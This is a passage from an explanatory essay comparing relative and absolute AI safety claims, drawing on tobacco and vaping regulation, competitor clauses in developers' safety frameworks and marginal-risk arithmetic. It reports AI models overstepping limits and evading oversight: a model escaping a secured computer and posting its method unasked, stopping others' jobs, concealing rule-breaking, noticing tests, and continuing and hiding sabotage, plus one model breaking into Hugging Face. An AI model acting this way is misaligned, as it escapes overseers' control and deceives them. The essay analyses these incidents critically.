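Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought current models posed little risk but worried about the superintelligent systems that might follow. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Safeguards can therefore be the best available for today's models and still be inadequate for the systems their developer is trying to build.

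The existing safeguards also had gaps, including the one named in the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article also reports that the company had rewritten its threshold for help with novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in its own report that its models might give such people significant help without meeting the new threshold.

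This does not disprove the comparison with the industry, because other developers may have had worse failures and kept quiet. Anthropic says it disclosed its own partly so that others would check for the same problem. But a lapse on this scale matters a great deal in judging whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever competitors do.

The same substitution can happen in conversation. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not been mainly concerned about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Soares is a committed critic and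 chose the excerpt, but if his account is fair, Cooper asked about the size of a risk and Amodei answered about which company deserved the blame.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause makes sense only if safeguards can be among the strongest in the industry and still not be strong enough.

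### What happened with "light" cigarettes

Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes for decades based on measured tar levels. From 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that drew a two-second puff once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke, so the machine recorded less tar. But smokers covered the holes with fingers or lips, drew harder and took more puffs.

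*Smokers' beliefs about "Light" and "Ultra Light" cigarettes* (Shiffman, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2001) surveyed about 2,100 daily smokers in the United States. On average, they thought light cigarettes reduced the health risk by 25% and ultra-light ones by 33%. But *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris, Thun and colleagues, 2004), which examined six years of data on about 940,000 adults, found that people who smoked low-tar or very low-tar brands were as likely to die of lung cancer as those who smoked medium-tar filter cigarettes.

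In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette manufacturers had used terms such as "light", "low" and "mild" to deceive smokers. In 2009, Congress banned these terms from labels and advertising unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits them. Even the claim that these cigarettes were safer than others was false, because it relied on a test that didn't account for how smokers' behaviour affected the harm they suffered.

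### The 95% estimate for e-cigarettes

The comparison between e-cigarettes and cigarettes is much sounder, because e-cigarettes burn no tobacco, but the best-known estimate of the difference is weaker. In *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach*, Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2014) asked 12 experts to score 12 products on 14 types of harm. Cigarettes scored almost 100 overall and e-cigarettes scored 4. In 2015, Public Health England, then a government agency, announced that vaping was around 95% less harmful than smoking.

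*The Lancet* attacked the announcement in an editorial, pointing out that Nutt and colleagues had acknowledged a lack of hard evidence for most products on most of the criteria. The figure summarized expert opinion, and no study had tracked vapers for 40 years. A later government-commissioned review by McNeill and colleagues, *Nicotine vaping in England* (2022), concluded more cautiously that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking in the short and medium term, but that it is not risk-free, particularly for people who have never smoked.

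Even if the 95% figure is right, it doesn't establish that vaping is safe. Smoking kills up to half of people who never quit. As a rough illustration, if vaping carried 5% of that risk, it would kill 1 in 40 lifelong users. Spread over 50 years, that is 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times Britain's upper limit for a risk imposed on the public. That limit doesn't apply to vaping, because people choose to vape, but few would call a product with that risk safe. Vaping also removes most of the risk only for people who would otherwise smoke, and it adds risk for people who would otherwise use nothing.

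In September 2019, the FDA sent a warning letter to the e-cigarette company JUUL. According to testimony cited in the letter, a JUUL representative had told school students that the product was "much safer than cigarettes" and that it was "totally safe".

### What US law requires before a company can claim lower risk

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, an American company needs an FDA order before it can market a tobacco product as less harmful. It has to show that the product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the population as a whole. The actual-use requirement addresses the failure of smoking-machine tests to reflect how people smoke.

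Under the population test, a safety claim also depends on how many people are exposed to the product. Suppose a new product carries a tenth of the risk of cigarettes. If a million smokers switch to it completely, the harm avoided equals that of 900,000 smokers. If ten million people who would never have smoked take it up, they suffer as much harm as a million smokers. If both happen, the population is worse off, even though the product is ten times safer than cigarettes.

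The law provides an easier route for products that reduce exposure to harmful chemicals but are too new for studies of disease. The company must show that the reduction is substantial and reasonably likely to lead to less illness or death. It must also test the wording of its claim on consumers, to show that they will not think the product has been proved less harmful. Each permission lasts at most five years, and the company must keep studying the product.

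In October 2019, the FDA let Swedish Match advertise that using General Snus, an oral tobacco, "instead of cigarettes" lowers the risk of six conditions, including lung cancer and heart disease. The wording specifies both the comparison with cigarettes and the risks that are lower. In July 2020, the agency let Philip Morris advertise that people who switch completely to IQOS, a device that heats tobacco, reduce their exposure to harmful chemicals. It did not let the company claim a lower risk of disease, because the evidence did not yet support that. In both cases, the FDA said its decision did not mean the product was safe.

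AI developers are subject to general laws against deceptive advertising, but they don't need a regulator's permission to call a model safer. If they did, most of the statements quoted above would need a named baseline, evidence from actual use, and tests of what customers took the words to mean.

### What people understand

Relative figures make a treatment sound better than absolute ones do. In *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk* (1993), Malenka, Baron and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs for a serious disease. They described one drug's benefit in relative terms and the other's in absolute terms. About 57% chose the drug with the relative figure, 15% chose the other, and the rest had no preference or could not decide.

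A Cochrane review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, pooled results from 35 studies of patients, health professionals and the public. Relative risk reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. People also judged the benefit to be larger when they saw relative reductions, by 0.41 standard deviations, although that estimate is less certain. Their understanding hardly differed between the two formats (0.02 standard deviations). Most of the choices were hypothetical, so the effect on real decisions may be smaller.

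Absolute numbers don't fully solve the problem, because many people struggle to apply any figure to their own case. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (1997), in *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography*, sent 500 women questionnaires that described the benefit of screening in different ways, and 61% replied. Only 6% of the women who got all three basic numeracy questions wrong could apply the information correctly, compared with 40% of those who got all three right.

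Labels can mislead even when they contain no numbers. *Impact of modified risk tobacco product claims on beliefs of US adults and adolescents* (El-Toukhy, Baig and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 4,797 adults and 969 adolescents. When a label claimed only that a product reduced exposure to chemicals, people also concluded that it was less risky to their health. *Public misperception that very low nicotine cigarettes are less carcinogenic* (Byron, Jeong and colleagues, 2018) found a similar inference in a survey of 650 smokers. About 47% thought that smoking such cigarettes for 30 years would be less likely to cause cancer than smoking ordinary ones, though nicotine is not what makes smoking carcinogenic.

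A doctor discussing a drug can usually tell a patient the starting risk, and anyone can look up how many smokers die. But someone who reads that a new AI model is 80% less likely to misbehave usually has no starting figure to apply the percentage to, so the mistake of reading "safer" as "safe" is probably harder to correct for AI.

### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer can keep relative and absolute safety claims separate. Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Mainly because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic did not offer it to the general public and instead gave selected partners access for defensive work.

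Anthropic compared the model with a mountaineering guide to explain how both statements could be true. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced one for harder climbs in more remote and dangerous places. The extra danger can outweigh the extra care. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow. People also trust it with more access and watch it less closely.

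If a new model fails a tenth as often per task as the old one, but people use it for five times as many tasks and each failure does four times the harm, the total harm doubles.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 5 million |
| Failures per year | 100 | 50 |
| Harm per failure | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $100,000 | $200,000 |

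If a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one but is used five times as much, and each failure does four times as much harm, the number of failures halves but the expected harm doubles (1/10 × 5 × 4 = 2). Even a company that counted every incident would see an improvement. At that failure rate, the new model does less harm overall only if the increase in use multiplied by the increase in severity is less than ten.

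Anthropic did not publish figures for all three factors, but the incidents it described fit the pattern. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model did so, and the researcher learned of it from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs as well. These early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

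The rates were very low. During internal testing, early versions broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. Most of the attempts it detected were obvious, and many failed. Still, a rate just below 1 in 10,000 would produce almost 10,000 attempts in a hundred million outputs. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions.

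Anthropic also made an absolute judgement. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk from misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company said the rating held for both the "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers, and the "absolute" risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The absolute measure is a demanding standard for a company to apply to itself, but the result is still an estimate of R. Anthropic gave no figure for "very low" and no numerical threshold to compare it with.

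There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Anthropic tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later use. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, so it may behave differently elsewhere. The later change from "very low" to "low" shows that such ratings can shift within months.

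Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, dispute the comparison with a mountain guide because a climber chooses the mountain and agrees to follow the guide. They think the public is more like passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine and to some extent the aircraft itself. They also cite tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model a record of sabotage already under way. The model continued the sabotage about twice as often as its predecessors and usually tried to hide it, although it did not begin any sabotage unprompted.

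Their objection to the analogy is good, but it concerns who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, and the arithmetic is the same for passengers as for climbers. The sabotage tests are more relevant to the claim that the model was the best-aligned so far. A model can behave better than its predecessor in most situations and worse in a few that matter, so any single ranking of models by alignment depends on how evaluators weigh those situations.

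### When "not safe enough" hides real differences

People can also make the reverse mistake of ignoring the differences between developers because none is safe enough. The two developers in section 1 have a 1% and a 10% risk of catastrophe, both far above the threshold of 1 in 10,000. But the gap between them is nine percentage points, or 900 times the threshold, so it should matter to a customer, an employee or an inspector who has time to visit only one of them.

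Public attitudes to vaping show the harm this mistake can do. McNeill and colleagues reported that only 34% of adult smokers in a 2021 survey knew that vaping was less harmful than smoking. Smokers who think the two are equally bad have little reason to switch, yet switching can help them stop smoking. In *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, Hajek, Phillips-Waller and colleagues (2019) studied 886 people attending English stop-smoking services. A year later, 18% of those given e-cigarettes were not smoking, compared with 10% of those given nicotine replacements such as patches and gum.

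Criticism of a single company can also distort the comparison. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. They accuse Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges.

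In the preamble, the signatories accuse Anthropic "and its rivals" of racing to build superintelligence, and single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. They do not claim that its competitors are safer, but someone who sees only the headline could easily conclude that Anthropic is the most dangerous developer and move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. When the signatories cite weakened pledges, they are comparing Anthropic with its own past, and a company that has relaxed its promises may still be more careful than one that never made any. They also do not state how much risk a safe AI company could carry.

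## Using a competitor's weaker safeguards as the baseline

Several frontier safety frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor has a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that when dangerous help is already available elsewhere, another source adds little risk. A company that uses such a clause lets its least careful rival influence how much protection it provides.

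### The clauses at six companies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, according to Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group. The table paraphrases the six policies as they stood then.

| Company | How another company's model could matter |
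|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a highly capable model without comparable protection. |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security for a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. |
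| Meta | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered how much ability a model added to existing tools, including models anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It considered whether a model gave material help beyond published research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described adjusting safeguards, whereas Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a new model with rivals' models when assessing its risk. A rival's release could therefore keep a new model below a threshold without anyone deciding to lower a safeguard. If Meta's wording is read literally, two models that can each enable the same attack are both not "critical", because the attack could happen using the other model. Williams and colleagues note that it was unclear how Meta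 applied the test in practice.

OpenAI's clause, which it added in April 2025, has the most detailed conditions. It applies when another developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it does all of the following:

- It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
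- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to validate the claim that they are more protective.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause within days. The promise to remain more protective than the other developer is relative and does not account for scale of use. OpenAI's safeguards could fail less often than a rival's and still let through more harm because more people use its model. The condition on overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. The clause does not require the company to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

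### What applies at OpenAI in late 2026

The clause still appears to be in force, although OpenAI has begun to replace the framework around it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that would build on the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI still used that framework to classify Astra's hacking ability, and linked to the April 2025 version. At the end of that month, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to set out its new practices.

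OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no clause about competitors. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless additional safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI could therefore loosen its voluntary rules in response to a competitor's conduct while this test stayed in place, though the test has no numerical limit.

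### How Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). This was an absolute commitment, but the policy gave no number for the acceptable level of risk.

The 2023 policy had a narrow exception. In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if AI could help in the defence, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, the company widened the exception into the clause in the table above, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge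 the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act.

Anthropic went much further in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It replaced the unconditional commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of other companies and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, keeps that structure. The table summarises both lists.

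| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections. It expects to meet the industry recommendation. | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. |
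| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers. | Make a similar argument that covers well-funded groups, including groups that try to steal the model. |
| AI with extensive access could sabotage important work | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk. It expects to meet the industry recommendation. | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. |
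| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment and obtain outside review. | Make a strong argument that hostile states, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause catastrophe. |

Anthropic's plan for automated research mostly lists work it will do, while its recommendation describes a result that a developer must demonstrate. So Anthropic could complete every item in its plan and still fall short of the level of safety it recommends. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk at that stage, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

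Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. (Whether a careful developer's presence really lowers total risk is a separate question, which section 7 takes up.)

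The same document states that the previous policy committed Anthropic to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That overstates the old promise, because the October 2024 clause already allowed the company to lower its safeguards in response to another developer. Version 3 was still a big change, because a rival's conduct now helps determine which commitments apply, whereas before it was grounds for an exception.

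### Why Anthropic must report absolute risk

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must acknowledge in the report when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's marginal contribution is small. For each type of threat, it must also analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Without this duty, a report could give only the company's small share of the risk and leave out the much larger total. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for the company to signal that it considers the industry's risk too high.

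When the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must also approve it.

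These requirements make it harder to use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse without saying so, but Anthropic can still conclude that the total risk is unacceptable and proceed anyway. Later updates did not restore the earlier commitment, though they strengthened the review process somewhat. Version 3.2, for example, let the trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

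### What critics say about version 3

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action and denies that it contains real commitments. Anthropic can change the policy at any time and decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong. Mowshowitz also points out that if the industry recommendations describe what it takes to keep AI safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

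Anthropic could reply that the world would still not be safe if it alone met the recommendations. That is true of total risk, but Mowshowitz's point is about the company's own systems, and other developers' failures do not bring Anthropic's residual risk, R, below the threshold, T.

The policy includes some commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level have contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their protection. If a competitor has a notably better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily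 by delaying.

Mowshowitz notes that the list omits the case he considers most likely, in which a strong rival has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. He presumes that Anthropic would then proceed. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the list does not cover, and version 3.1 clarified that it remained free to pause. Its decision in November 2026 to pause the general release of new advanced models shows that it may do more than it has promised. But the policy does not require a pause in this case, so Anthropic can decide both whether to pause and for how long.

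### Three judgements about a competitor

Before relying on a competitor clause, a developer has to judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards, and how its own response would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues found that company frameworks did not explain how to make any of these judgements.

The developer must establish that the rival's model has passed a dangerous capability threshold, which is difficult even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company knows less about a competitor's model, and may have to rely on published results that come from different tests or overstate what the model can do.

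Judging safeguards is harder still, because competitors keep some measures secret and an outsider cannot detect all of them by sending questions to a model. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Cooperation can help, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but OpenAI warned that the results did not allow an exact comparison.

Finally, the developer must decide how much it can relax its safeguards without meaningfully increasing total risk. To do so, it must define a meaningful increase and estimate how attackers, users and other developers will respond.

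If a company had an 80% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. The errors may also favour the company. If it overestimates the rival's abilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it will conclude that it can relax its own safeguards, which is cheaper, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to make these mistakes.

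The EU Code of Practice's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models avoids some of this difficulty because it requires the developer to know enough about the model it uses for comparison. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code also seems to let a developer compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. They consider it less clear whether a developer may compare itself with competitors when setting other safeguards.

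### When total risk would stay the same

Even with perfect information about a competitor, the effect of weaker safeguards depends on the type of harm.

For misuse, total risk stays the same only under fairly demanding conditions: attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack. A careful developer's model blocks 99% of those who try it, while a rival's equally capable model blocks 50%. If everyone knows about the rival's model and can use it, 500 people get help, and weaker safeguards at the careful developer would not change that. But suppose only 200 people know about the rival's model and use it, while the other 800 use the careful developer's better-known one. Then 100 people get help from the rival's model and 8 from the careful developer's, for a total of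 108.

If the careful developer weakens its safeguards until they block only 60%, the number who get help rises to 420. Its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's, as OpenAI's clause would require, but almost four times as many people get help as before. The rise could be larger if the models have different strengths, since an attacker could use one to plan an attack and the other to write the software for it.

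For accidents, the argument is much weaker, because the people harmed are mostly ordinary users who were not looking for dangerous help. Williams and colleagues cite bad medical advice and chatbots that assist suicide attempts. Suppose a rival with 50 million users harms 10 in every million of them a year, and a more careful developer with 100 million users harms 1 in every million. Together they harm 600 people a year. If the careful developer adopts the rival's standards, the total rises to 1,500, and the additional 900 people are all its own users.

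The argument also fits loss of control poorly, because a rival's poor control of its model does not make another company's model less likely to escape human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost twice the risk from one. The increase would be smaller if the same hidden flaw would cause both to fail, and could be larger if escaped systems shared code or reinforced each other's harmful behaviour.

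### Three developers with an 80% risk each

A simpler version of the three-developer example in section 1 reveals a further problem with the claim that one company's contribution is small. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The world avoids catastrophe only if all three avoid it, so the total risk is:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 99.2%

Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 99.2%. If one stops, the total falls only to 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points. The three marginal figures add up to 9.6 points, which leaves out about 90 points of the total risk.

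The marginal risk is small because the other two developers are so dangerous. If each developer had a 1% risk instead, the total would be 2.97%, and removing one would lower it to 1.99%. Each developer's marginal risk would be 0.98 percentage points, almost all of its own risk. A developer's excuse for taking a given risk therefore gets better as its competitors become more reckless, which makes marginal risk a bad test of whether the developer's conduct is acceptable.

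The example also shows why Anthropic and Google DeepMind emphasise action by the whole industry. If one of the three developers lowers its own risk from 80% to 10%, the total risk falls only from 99.2% to 96.4%. If all three do so, it falls to 27.1%. Once two developers have become safer, the third can lower the total from 83.8% to 27.1% by following them. Because safeguards achieve more when others adopt them too, the first developer to act may do most of its good by making it easier for the rest to follow, an effect that is left out of any calculation that holds competitors' behaviour fixed.

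These figures assume that the risks are independent. But the developers use similar technology, so one mistaken belief about how to control AI could make them all fail together. If their failures were perfectly correlated, the total risk would be 80% whether there were three developers or one, so each of the three could claim a marginal risk of zero.

### Baselines that move

The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline determines whether such increases are visible. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, found that developers were inconsistent about specifying which they used.

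Some current policies use fixed baselines. OpenAI's tier for known biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021. For new weapons of this kind, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Microsoft instead compares with currently available open-weight models, so its baseline moves as those models improve.

Small increases in risk compound when the baseline moves, as with the successive product generations in section 2. If each new model raises the total risk by 10% over the level before its release, ten releases multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Five companies that each release two models a year would make ten releases in one year.

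Suppose the companies adopt a rule against any model that raises risk by more than 50%. If they measure against the original level, the fourth release passes, at 46% above it, and the fifth fails, at 61%. If they measure against the level just before each release, every model passes, because each adds only 10%. A stricter limit on each release would not solve the problem, since a company limited to 5% per release could still add about 10% over two releases.

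Safeguards can weaken gradually in the same way. Each company may reasonably conclude that its own small reduction in protection hardly affects the total, but the reductions add up across the industry. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster decline, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid falling behind. The least responsible developer then sets the standard for everyone. The European transport rule GAMAB instead compares a new system with an accepted level of safety.

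Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last step is the hardest for a single company, because it can report how much risk its own model adds but cannot see or control everything its competitors do. A fixed baseline would show how far risk had risen since a known date, but someone would still have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

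### Whether stricter safeguards are wasted

The best defence of competitor clauses is that a safeguard with no effect on total risk wastes money and staff time that could have gone to a useful one. Safeguards can require substantial resources and delay development. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

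Pointing to a competitor's weaker safeguards is a good defence in some cases. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year to protect a model from theft, but the model is no more capable or dangerous than one anyone can download for free. A thief would gain little by stealing it, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The company could probably reduce risk more by spending the money on something else, such as finding weaknesses in its other systems.

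This reasoning covers only safeguards that keep people from getting something they can easily get elsewhere. Monitoring is mostly meant to catch a company's own models when they misbehave. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and another developer's poor monitoring would not have made that break-in any less harmful. The reasoning also doesn't cover safeguards against bad medical advice, because a user who gets good advice from one chatbot benefits even if another chatbot gives bad advice.

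A company that drops a safeguard under a competitor clause does not have to spend the savings on safety. If it uses the money to build a more capable model sooner, total risk could rise even though the safeguard had not been reducing it. Stricter safeguards may also benefit the company by preparing it for future regulation and giving it a reputation for safety, which can attract customers and staff.

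Other industries rarely accept this defence. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. None of the mine owners protects the worker. Each can correctly argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four mines would still have caused the disease, but some courts would hold every owner liable. An AI company that weakened its safeguards because of a competitor might face a similar claim, and its earlier safeguards would be evidence that it knew about the danger.

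## The argument that a safer developer lowers total risk

Under a competitor clause, a careful company takes its rivals' behaviour as given and adapts to it. Anthropic's founders started from the idea that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. If they are right, the company can lower the total risk from AI even though its own models add some. This is the counterfactual claim from section 1.

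### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's founding. Amodei thought the risk of disaster depended on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and was not fixed, as people often imagined. A company that built AI carefully and still made money would put pressure on the others to match it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

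The argument depends on five premises:

- Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company does.
- How they build it makes a large difference to the risk.
- The careful company really is safer, and stays so under commercial pressure.
- Other developers copy its practices.
- The copying removes more risk than the company adds through its own models and by speeding up the field.

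Few people would now dispute that AI development would continue without Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws. But today's competition is weaker evidence about the decision to found the company in 2021, because Anthropic has helped to create it. Whether the world is better off because Anthropic exists is a separate question from whether it would be better off if Anthropic stopped now, and the answers could differ.

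There is good evidence that safeguards matter for current models. OpenAI's Astra, for example, refused forbidden hacking requests far more often than an older model did. It is less clear that a developer's care would make as much difference for superintelligence, because nobody yet knows which precautions would work.

Amodei listed nine decisions in a post on October 21 to show that Anthropic makes real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when stronger protections against hacking were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote, as quoted in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei also cited Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and its safeguards against biological weapons, which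 are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against the company.

These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. They don't show how much risk it removed, because the cost of a precaution doesn't determine how well it works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases. Some evidence also points the other way. According to Gaydio, a British radio station, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had chosen not to give Britain's AI Security Institute its newest model for pre-release tests.

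Amodei's evidence that rivals copy Anthropic comes mostly from recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei has an interest in the claim, and his account names neither the practices nor the companies. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because the same regulatory pressure could have led every company to write one. Better evidence would be a series of dated cases in which rivals adopted a practice soon after losing recruits over it and before any law required it.

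The last premise is the hardest to establish. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better if Anthropic leads the industry, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. But the strategy could have raised standards and still increased total risk, if the harm from the faster pace outweighed the benefit of the higher standards.

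### A worked example with four developers

Suppose three developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fourth, more careful developer has a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, the calculation in section 6 extends to all four:

total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × (1 − r₄)

where each r is one developer's risk. The table shows how the total depends on what the careful developer does to the others.

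| Situation | Risk from each rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
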